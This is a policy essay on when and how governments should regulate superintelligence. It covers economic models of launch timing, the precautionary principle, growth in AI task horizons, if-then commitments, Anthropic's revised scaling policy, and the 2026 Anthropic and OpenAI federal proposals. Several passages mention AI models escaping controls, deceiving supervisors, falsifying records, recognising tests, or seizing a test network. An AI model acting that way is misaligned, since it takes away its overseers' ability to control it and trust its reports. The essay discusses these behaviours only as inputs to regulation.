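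Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added the option of pausing to Jones's model. According to an August 2025 correction to the post, a coding error had hidden some of the best answers, and pausing was sometimes optimal after all. A government should probably not rely heavily on any single run of these models.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on learning before it is too late

Jones assumes that society knows the odds of catastrophe when it decides, but *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about them over time. The economy in the model has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

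Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If μ is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, and λ is the rate at which a disaster would show itself, then μ changes over time at the rate:

−λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In their example μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is one to come, takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 quiet years μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. A sector should adopt when:

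gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck with it)

where η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, which they set at a half. The loss includes the output of the old technology as well as the damage from the new one. The safest sectors should therefore go first and the most dangerous ones last. With damage between one and five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

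Solving Acemoglu and Lensman's condition for the two ends of the range helps explain why a better technology should take longer to adopt. The least dangerous sector switches after about 9 years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one, because the gains arrive sooner. The most dangerous sector waits longer with the faster technology, because the damage would grow faster too. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a precautionary motive. It doesn't depend on any special fear of risk, since the planner in their model maximises expected output minus damage.

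In this model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, the externality Weil describes. Sector-specific taxes would correct this. If the government doesn't know enough to set them, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

The years in these results shouldn't be taken as forecasts for superintelligence. The mathematics works only if the technology's growth rate is lower than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example, so Jones's 10% growth would not fit. The model also covers only adoption, so it leaves out accidents inside an AI company before release.

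Its weakest assumption is that society learns about harm over time regardless of how much it uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that society learns through use, so wider adoption reveals harm sooner. Suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, also damage of 4. With nothing to learn, society should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If one period of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful and society can then stop, the value of that information raises the threshold to about 39%, given a mild discount on the second period.

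Gans's result depends on being able to stop adoption. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that caution is again the better policy, although a small trial can still be worthwhile. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. A government should encourage early use where it can reverse a mistake and slow it where it can't, and the clearest examples of irreversible mistakes involve superintelligence. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit either kind of learning exactly, because OpenAI learned about the danger before release but had to build and run the models to do so.

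*Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, a later paper by Gans, finds that liability after harm works better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios. Liability is less effective for a catastrophe because, as Shavell points out, a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to make people worry about superintelligence, has written a paper that largely favours building it soon. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only people who already exist and looks mainly at their life expectancy.

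Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, then launching is better when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. A government could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which it falls, and let m₀ and m₁ be the annual death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best time to wait is:

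t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or no time at all if this comes out negative. With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the answer is about eight months. With a risk of 50% it is 9.4 years.

The equation implies that if risk falls by a tenth each year, one should launch as soon as it reaches 18.6%, whatever the starting risk. Applying the break-even rule one year at a time shows why. At 18.6%, another year of waiting would remove almost 2 percentage points of risk, but 2.5% of the population would die during that year, and most of them would have survived a launch.

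The best launch date also depends heavily on other assumptions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, an immediate launch is best when all years of life count equally, but a 29-year wait is best when people discount the future at 3% a year. At that discount rate, an immediate launch is best again if life after the launch would be twice as good.

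Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady pace. He expects it to improve fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. If tests can also reveal how risky the system is, the best plan is to launch when the results are good and wait when they are bad, rather than set a date in advance. This fits a requirement to test before deployment better than it fits light rules. But Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

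The weakest assumption is how many years of life a launch would add. If it gave people 20 extra years instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk in the simple choice would drop from 97% to 33%. The same change has a larger effect in the timing equation. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to almost eleven years. Superintelligence might well cure ageing, but somebody would still have to test the treatments and get them to billions of people. Bostrom also notes that if ordinary medicine or weaker AI cut death rates first, fewer people would die during the wait.

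In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the paper leaves out future generations, which Bostrom had made central to the subject. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

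The first objection is right about the paper's limits, which Bostrom acknowledges. The second is a guess about public opinion, but it identifies a real weakness. Bostrom allows for people valuing extra years less as their lives get longer, but the curvature he takes from health economics, 0.26, is mild. Leaving discounting aside, someone with that preference would still accept about a 93% risk of death for 35 times as many years. Jones assumes strong curvature for money and none for years of life, so life extension unsurprisingly dominates both models. Estimates from people choosing between ordinary medical treatments are weak evidence about a choice between 40 years and 1,400.

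### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which regulators had long before current AI models, holds that a government may act against a serious danger before there is scientific proof of it. People often confuse its two forms.

The strong form of the precautionary principle, which Thierer rejects, forbids a risky activity until its promoters show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists and environmental activists in 1998, comes close to this by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The cost-benefit form allows precautions without proof of harm, but only if they are worth their cost. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is nearer to this form, since it refers to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

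The strong form of the precautionary principle gives a clear answer for a technology that can only do harm, but superintelligence might either cause human extinction or prevent a pandemic that would otherwise cause it. Since nobody can show that building it or refusing to build it is safe, the principle should forbid both. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the strong principle rules out every option, including doing nothing.

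A defender could reply that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, so the principle should apply only to the new technology. Many people hold that view about individuals, and it removes the contradiction in the principle. The view is less convincing for a government, because banning a life-saving technology is also a government action.

A cost-benefit analysis can weigh the danger of launching superintelligence against the dangers of waiting. Suppose that only the survival of humanity matters, that other causes carry a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, and that a successful superintelligence would remove that risk. Waiting another year is then worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than it adds from other causes. If Bostrom's 20% starting risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the risk has dropped to 0.9%. If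 the other dangers were ten times greater, the best wait would shrink to about 8 years, so even someone who thinks only of future generations would have reason to launch sooner in a more dangerous world.

Twenty-nine years of steady progress is optimistic, since Bostrom expects researchers to solve the easiest problems first. Still, the comparison shows that the cost-benefit form can be very strict. It would support a delay only if the delay made people much safer, but in that case it would support waiting for decades.

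### Which inputs evidence could settle

The next table starts from Bostrom's case of a 20% risk and changes one input at a time. The rows on smaller gains in lifespan and on humanity's survival come from the calculations above, and the others from Bostrom's tables.

| Change to the starting case | Best wait | Could evidence settle the input? |
|---|---|---|
| None (risk falls by a tenth a year) | 8 months | |
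| Starting risk is 5% | None | Partly |
| Starting risk is 50% | 9.4 years | Partly |
| Risk falls by only 1% a year | None | To a large extent |
| Risk falls by half each year | 2.6 years | To a large extent |
| A launch adds 20 years of life, not 1,360 | 10.8 years | Partly |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 2.6 years | No |
| Only humanity's survival counts | 29 years | No |

The probability of catastrophe gets the most attention, but evidence can narrow the estimates only so far. Jones's 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened. Tests and incidents can show that a model escapes its controls or falsifies its records, and such evidence should change the estimates. But nobody can observe how often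 superintelligence causes extinction and then adjust the rules.

How much to discount the future and whose lives to count are mostly ethical questions. Surveys can show how people trade the present against the future, which would help test Häggström's guess, but they can't show whether a government should give less weight to a death in 2126 than to one today. Discounting favors a longer wait when superintelligence would only extend life, but a shorter one when life afterwards would be far better. In Jones's model, with γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% for an AI that brings infinite wealth, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the AI also halves the death rate. Concern for future generations is therefore not always a reason for caution, at least if longer lives for them count as a benefit.

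How much a delay would improve safety is the input that research could do most to settle and that governments have measured least. An evaluator could take AI models of similar ability built a year apart and count how often each tries to escape, deceives its supervisors or falsifies its records. If the newer model does so half as often, safety methods are improving quickly. The measurement would be imperfect, because models can sometimes recognise a test and because methods that work on today's systems may fail on much more capable ones. It would still be better than the invented rates in all these analyses, and it would show whether a delay could help at all. If safety doesn't improve while developers wait, a temporary delay only postpones the same risk, and the remaining choice is whether to accept that risk or never build the system.

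## Preparing now and tightening rules when a trigger is met

Nobody has measured how much safer a delay would make superintelligence. A government that adopts strict rules now may therefore give up a lot for little safety, while one that waits for proof may act too late. Some researchers propose that governments build the ability to regulate first and use it once there is evidence that stricter rules are needed. Most rules would stay light for now, but officials would already have the staff, information and legal powers to tighten them quickly.

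### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, explains why regulation is hard to time. When a technology is new, governments can easily change how it develops, but nobody knows what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei cites this dilemma as one reason he thinks detailed AI rules would have been a mistake in 2023 and 2024.

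The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than legislatures can write and amend laws. Winter and Bullock argue that exponential growth makes the problem worse, because institutions tend not to believe in it until too late. They write that for more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

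METR's time horizons give a rough idea of the size of the problem for AI:

growth in time horizon = 2^(months of delay / doubling time in months)

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a law takes 24 months to write, pass and bring into force, horizons will double 6.7 times, and the law will apply to systems with horizons about 100 times longer than when drafting began. A 27-hour horizon would grow to about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. Two years is not unusually slow. Illinois will take almost 18 months just to go from signing its frontier law to requiring the first audits, enough time for horizons to double five times, a 32-fold increase.

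The hundredfold figure is an extrapolation that depends heavily on which trend continues. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
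| 130.8 days (trend since 2023) | 7 times | 48 times | 330 times |
| 196.5 days (whole record) | 4 times | 13 times | 48 times |

There are good reasons to doubt the top row. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress on checkable tasks, is harder to use for work like choosing a new research direction. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon for real work inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed stronger people on its harder tasks, which might distort the doubling time. Growth could also be faster than the table suggests. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI's contribution to AI research could compound very quickly.

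A horizon 100 times longer doesn't mean 100 times the danger. But even on the slowest trend, the horizon grows 13-fold in two years, which is more than enough to make a number in a statute obsolete.

### Radical optionality

The essay by Winter and Bullock, published in April 2026, is the fullest case for preparing first. It rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
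2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

They conclude that governments should avoid overregulating for now and do everything they can to be ready. They answer libertarians, who will probably resist the third assumption most, by saying that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. The fourth assumption separates their position from simply waiting. Private AI salaries can be many times what a government pays, and an agency can't hire a staff of experts in the middle of an emergency.

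"Radical" refers to the amount of effort. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money and political capital on preparation, and accept a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted. This makes sense for money, since even a large agency costs little compared with the economic stakes of an industrial revolution. It makes less sense for political capital, because a legislature that spends a year fighting over audits may not have the support to pass anything else.

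They recommend these measures, among others:

- Reporting: companies would publish what they safely can and send more sensitive test results to a federal office. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.
- Audits: independent or government auditors would check both a company's safety plan and whether the company follows it.
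- Whistleblower protection: a federal law would protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 protects only some employees, mainly those who work on catastrophic risk.
- Evaluation capacity: Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times its funding.
- Flexible definitions: an agency would define "frontier model" and update the definition as the technology changes, so that the legislature needn't pass a new act each time.

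They say these measures would hinder innovation very little because taxpayers would bear most of the expense. This is convincing for reporting, since no AI company that the Biden rule would have covered objected to its basic idea. They concede that audits are a heavier burden. A less obvious problem with flexible definitions is that a start-up can't rely on an exemption that an agency may withdraw next year. They suspect that the drafters of SB 1047 added its $100 million cost threshold, which soon became outdated, to reassure start-ups.

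Winter and Bullock's example of a law written too early is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to control home copying of digital music. The act required manufacturers of digital recorders to build in a system that blocked copies of copies, and to pay royalties on the machines. People soon began copying music on personal computers instead, and the act's definition of a recorder didn't cover those. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that it didn't cover an early MP3 player either. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight.

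The act shows the danger of writing today's machines into a legal definition. It is weaker evidence for waiting, since an agency with the power to update the definition might have kept the law useful. Congress was also risking little more than record companies' income by getting a law on music copying wrong, whereas a useless law on a dangerous technology could leave people unprotected while they believe that somebody is in charge.

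### If-then commitments

A legislature can pass a strict rule now and delay most of its cost by attaching it to a condition. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained how in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer must delay if they aren't ready. Writing such a commitment takes four steps:

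1. Name the capability. Karnofsky's example is a model that could advise a malicious person without specialist training so well that they would have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.
2. Choose a test. Nobody can ask volunteers to build such a weapon, so evaluators use substitutes. They might set laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, or ask the model questions that an expert could answer. The questions are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, while one that passes needs a harder test.
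3. Set the safeguards. The company must make sure that determined users can't get the advice, which a team of experts checks by trying to get it. It must also guard the model's parameters well enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them.
4. State the consequence. A developer without these safeguards may not release the model or even store it, and will probably have to pause further development when there are signs that a model is getting close.

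People who disagree about when, or whether, AI will reach a given capability can still agree on a rule that requires safeguards once it does. Those who expect the capability next year expect the safeguards to apply then, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing.

Companies adopted the idea before governments did. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI's framework at the time rated models from low to critical in four categories of risk. The company would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind named the dangerous capabilities but left itself free to choose the safeguards case by case.

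Karnofsky thought in 2024 that policymakers might be able to turn proven commitments into regulation in two years or so. They have gone only part of the way. State laws now make developers publish safety frameworks, but the companies still choose the triggers. A legislature that wanted to choose one itself could write something like this, with invented numbers:

1. This section applies to any frontier model that takes control of CAISI's test network, without human help, in at least 2 of 20 attempts.
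2. An evaluator licensed by CAISI shall run the test as soon as training ends, with the same tools and computing budget that the developer would give the model.
3. The developer shall keep the model's parameters on systems that meet CAISI's security standard, and shall block misuse well enough that outside experts fail to obtain a working attack in 200 hours.
4. Until CAISI confirms that the developer has done both, the developer shall not release the model or run it outside an isolated environment.
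5. The developer may appeal within 30 days, but these restrictions apply in the meantime.

Even under this clause, whether a model triggers the rule depends a lot on chance. A model that can take over the network in one attempt out of ten would succeed fewer than twice in 20 attempts, and so escape the rule, about 39% of the time. If one success were enough to trigger the rule, that model would escape only 12% of the time, but the rule would also catch 18% of models that succeed once in a hundred attempts. The legislature has to decide which mistake is worse. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards begin when tests suggest that the capability is near.

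If-then commitments also suit some dangers better than others. The Carnegie Endowment paper says they work poorly for harm that builds up through many small incidents, since there is no single point at which to act. They can't cover a danger nobody has thought of, although some safeguards, such as protection against theft, would help with several dangers.

### Triggers that people dispute or move

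Anthropic has more public experience with triggers than any government, and it has found them hard to use. Anthropic (2026) explained when it revised its policy that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge by February 2026. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

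A similar dispute arose in November over AI research. Under the July version of Anthropic's policy, a threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, concluded from METR's report that the company seemed to have crossed it already. METR's central estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, and outsiders can't see much of the evidence for that estimate.

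When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic handled the biological case sensibly by applying stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule the danger out. A law could require the same by treating a trigger as met unless the developer shows that its model is below it. That would bring some safe models under strict rules, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

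Companies can also change their triggers. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and instead made it a "checkpoint" that called for more testing. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

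Many of these changes may have been improvements. Anthropic said, for instance, that testing every three months had made its teams test often instead of well. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a change improves a trigger or weakens it when the company making the change is the one the trigger would restrict. A law could let an agency replace an outdated test quickly but require a public hearing before anyone weakened the capability threshold or the safeguards.

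People can also get used to a danger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and says that models have since done this or come close to it. The exercise is a little unfair because its author chose the triggers after seeing what happened, but it is still a good argument for writing triggers down before anyone has a product to protect.

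### Preparation that never arrives

A government can easily wait without preparing, because preparation needs votes and money. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would override state laws but would also give CAISI $100 million a year, make it an independent regulator and let it write rules for auditors. Its sponsors released the draft only for discussion, and it has not become law. Bullock opposes it as written because he thinks it overrides state laws too broadly.

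A government that hasn't prepared can still impose strict rules. In June, the administration made Anthropic withdraw its models. Bullock argues that the decision apparently caught officials unprepared, and that they had to improvise with export controls not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company. If he is right, the lack of a proper law made the government's response harsher and less predictable.

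Others fear the opposite, that a well-equipped agency will look for reasons to use its powers. Winter and Bullock answer that their measures mostly produce information, and they leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them. That makes their plan safer but less complete. An agency that learns of a danger but has no authority to act must ask the legislature for a new law, and the 24-month delay begins again. To solve the pacing problem, the legislature has to enact both the trigger and the response in advance.

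### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

In the original version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade other companies and governments that they should act too.
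- The political climate had turned against regulation, and federal action on safety had been slow.
- One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

The new Anthropic policy adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

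Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations, if it lacks a strong case that the model is safe enough. One is when Anthropic clearly has a significant lead. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, which Anthropic would then have to match. These promises don't cover a close race against a careless rival, where the danger is probably greatest.

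Karnofsky, who worked on the revision, gives a further reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He thought the old policy gave staff the wrong incentives. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready without something like a pause, perhaps for years. He thought such a pause would be bad for the company and the world, so anyone assessing the models would have been under pressure to find them still below the thresholds.

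This is a strong argument against letting a company judge its own trigger, but a much weaker one against triggers set in law, because an outside evaluator has no product to launch. A national law would also bind domestic competitors equally, which would remove much of the third reason and the executive's complaint. Foreign rivals and ambiguous tests would remain problems.

Several readers of Karnofsky's post felt that Anthropic had broken a promise. One wrote that employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that a company that can change a commitment at any time hasn't really made one. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. His 2024 paper supports this, since he wrote there that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing and suggested that such commitments include escape clauses. He also admits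 that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment.

Existing law in California and New York requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer that removes a commitment from its framework no longer has to keep it.

### Whether the time for preparation alone has passed

Amodei wrote in June that measures to preserve optionality were "not enough" and that frontier models now needed binding rules. Winter and Bullock had responded to calls for immediate strict regulation in April. They argued that governments are bad at predicting technology and that rules are hard to change once adopted. They also argued that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger if research continued in authoritarian states, and that restricting powerful AI could allow a nuclear war or a pandemic that it might have prevented. A ban or an international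 treaty had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, they said, so even people who wanted one should support preparation in the meantime.

These replies are stronger against a ban than against Amodei's proposal of tests for a few large developers. His argument about cyberattacks also requires little prediction, because Mythos already exists. Winter and Bullock say that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal and might have done significant harm. They also accept that substantive regulation could become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing. So on cyberattacks, they and Amodei disagree mostly about whether the trigger has been met.

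Bullock has since moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position. By July he was calling federal legislation "an urgent necessity", though he still wanted transparency and audits and did not ask for a general power to block releases. He criticised the draft bill because it did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate.

Amodei's argument is more convincing on cyberattacks, because the government would learn little about whether the danger is real by waiting longer. For biological weapons and loss of control, preparing first is still reasonable if Congress writes the triggers and their consequences into law now, while most developers are still below them.

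## Mandatory testing and the power to block a release

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a detailed plan for binding federal rules. Both want published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and outside scrutiny of the largest developers. But if a model does badly in its tests, OpenAI would let the developer decide whether to release it, while Anthropic wants government to have some way to block the release.

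### The two proposals

Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, together with Amodei's essay. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen below the compute threshold, and Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

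Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to:

- publish a safety framework and certify every year that they had followed it;
- publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, when they release a model that is materially more capable than their earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards;
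- publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months;
- report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them;
- regularly engage an independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment.

The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models. It would then state in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of each risk.

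Anthropic lists several options for blocking a model and says policymakers could start with the lighter ones. In the fullest version, an agency could act on any of four violations: the developer hasn't published the required documents, the evaluator wasn't independent or qualified, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the developer or evaluator has found that the models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

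The menu also includes three protections against abuse of this power. Congress could make the agency sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. It could allow the agency to act only on the four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. And it could require the agency to treat equally capable models equally, and provide a fast appeal to the courts.

OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days earlier, would turn the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, including a yearly audit by an outside firm. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would also have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend improvements, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model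 without penalty.

The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants the federal framework to displace those that cover the same frontier risks. Anthropic says Congress should displace state law only if it enacts a regime at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and even then only for the functions the federal law takes over.

### One model under both schemes

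Imagine a company that earns $4 billion a year from AI and plans to launch a new model on 1 March. Its own tests suggest that the safeguards are good enough, but the evaluator disagrees. Even with the filters on, the model gave the evaluator's testers enough help that someone with an ordinary biology degree would have a serious chance of making a dangerous virus. The company thinks the tests were unrealistic and wants to go ahead.

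| Stage | OpenAI's scheme | Anthropic's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | CAISI evaluates the model, if it can finish by the deadline | The company tests the model, and an independent evaluator may also have examined it |
| Bad result | CAISI recommends fixes, and the company publishes the findings and its response | The evaluator publishes its disagreement with the company |
| 1 March | The company may launch | The company may be able to launch, depending on how Congress words the law |
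| After launch | Lawsuits and bad publicity | The agency can seek fines or restrictions on the model |

Under OpenAI's scheme, CAISI might advise the company to give detailed biology answers only to verified researchers. The company could publish this advice, explain why it disagreed and launch on 1 March without breaking the law. Federal agencies might still be able to buy the model, because OpenAI would have them refuse models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and this one has, although it did badly.

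The public warning would still drive away some business customers, and a company that had ignored it would be in a weak position in court after an accident. But a pandemic could cost far more than the company is worth, so Shavell's problem remains. Anyone looking for help with a biological weapon could also learn from the warning which model to try.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed each provision of OpenAI's blueprint and concluded that an evaluator that can't withhold permission "effectively is not really a gate". She thinks publicity and liability are workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, because neither can undo one. She also sees the case for OpenAI's design, which avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its product.

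OpenAI's deadline rule makes matters worse, because it lets a developer release a model if the evaluation isn't finished in time. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, each evaluation takes 30 days, and the legal deadline is 45 days. If five developers submit models in the same week, CAISI will finish two on day 30, two on day 60 and the last on day 90. Three developers could release their models after day 45 without waiting for a result. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should bring a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The rule protects developers from an agency that blocks a model by never finishing its evaluation, and an extension with a fixed end would mostly preserve that protection.

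Anthropic's scheme gives the public more protection, but less than the phrase "power to block" suggests. Its framework does not say that the independent evaluation must finish before a release. The risk-related violation also applies to models "as deployed", and on 28 February the public can't yet use this model, so if the wording is taken literally, the agency might have to wait for the launch before it could act. If Congress had also chosen the court route, the agency would then have to sue, although Anthropic would allow temporary orders when a catastrophe was imminent.

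Government action a few days after release may be tolerable if the model runs only on the company's own servers, since the company can switch it off. Acting that late would be useless for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. In his essay, Amodei calls for government to block or reverse releases, so he presumably wants to stop a dangerous model before its release. A law that did this would have to make the evaluation a condition of release and let the agency act against a planned launch.

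The evaluator could also clear a model that the agency's own scientists judge dangerous. If Congress had adopted Anthropic's limit on discretion, the agency could not act on its scientists' judgment. It could only argue that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time. This limit protects developers from a hostile official, but it also leaves the most important decision, whether the model is too dangerous to release, to the evaluator.

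### Who the evaluator works for

OpenAI's yearly audits have the same weakness as those under the White House accord, because the developer would hire and pay the auditor. Bullock expects the same arrangement in Illinois to start a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers pick the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government or a common industry fund could pay evaluators, and that evaluators might have to wait before taking a job at a company they had reviewed. Agencies could also rate evaluators on the quality of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random. If one of five licensed evaluators passes everything, a developer that can choose could use that evaluator every time, but random assignment would select it only a fifth of the time. Anthropic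 presents most of these remedies as possibilities. Its only firm requirement is that an evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest.

Khan asks why the evaluators need to be private. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. A government team could start sooner, would not depend on the developers for fees, and could work more closely with classified information about weapons.

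Her case is good for the few evaluations that could lead to a block, but staffing them would be difficult. CAISI would have to recruit from the companies it evaluates, because hardly anyone else has the expertise, and many of those recruits would later want to go back. OpenAI proposes faster hiring and competitive pay, but Khan points out that the hiring powers it cites as a model speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap. She would add cooling-off periods and recusal rules.

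Independence also depends on who writes the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with frontier developers, using data they supply. CAISI can hardly avoid this, since the companies have most of the data, but a developer that helps define the measure also helps decide when its own models count as dangerous. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

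### How aircraft and drugs get approval

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed or misused. He takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his main model for AI regulation.

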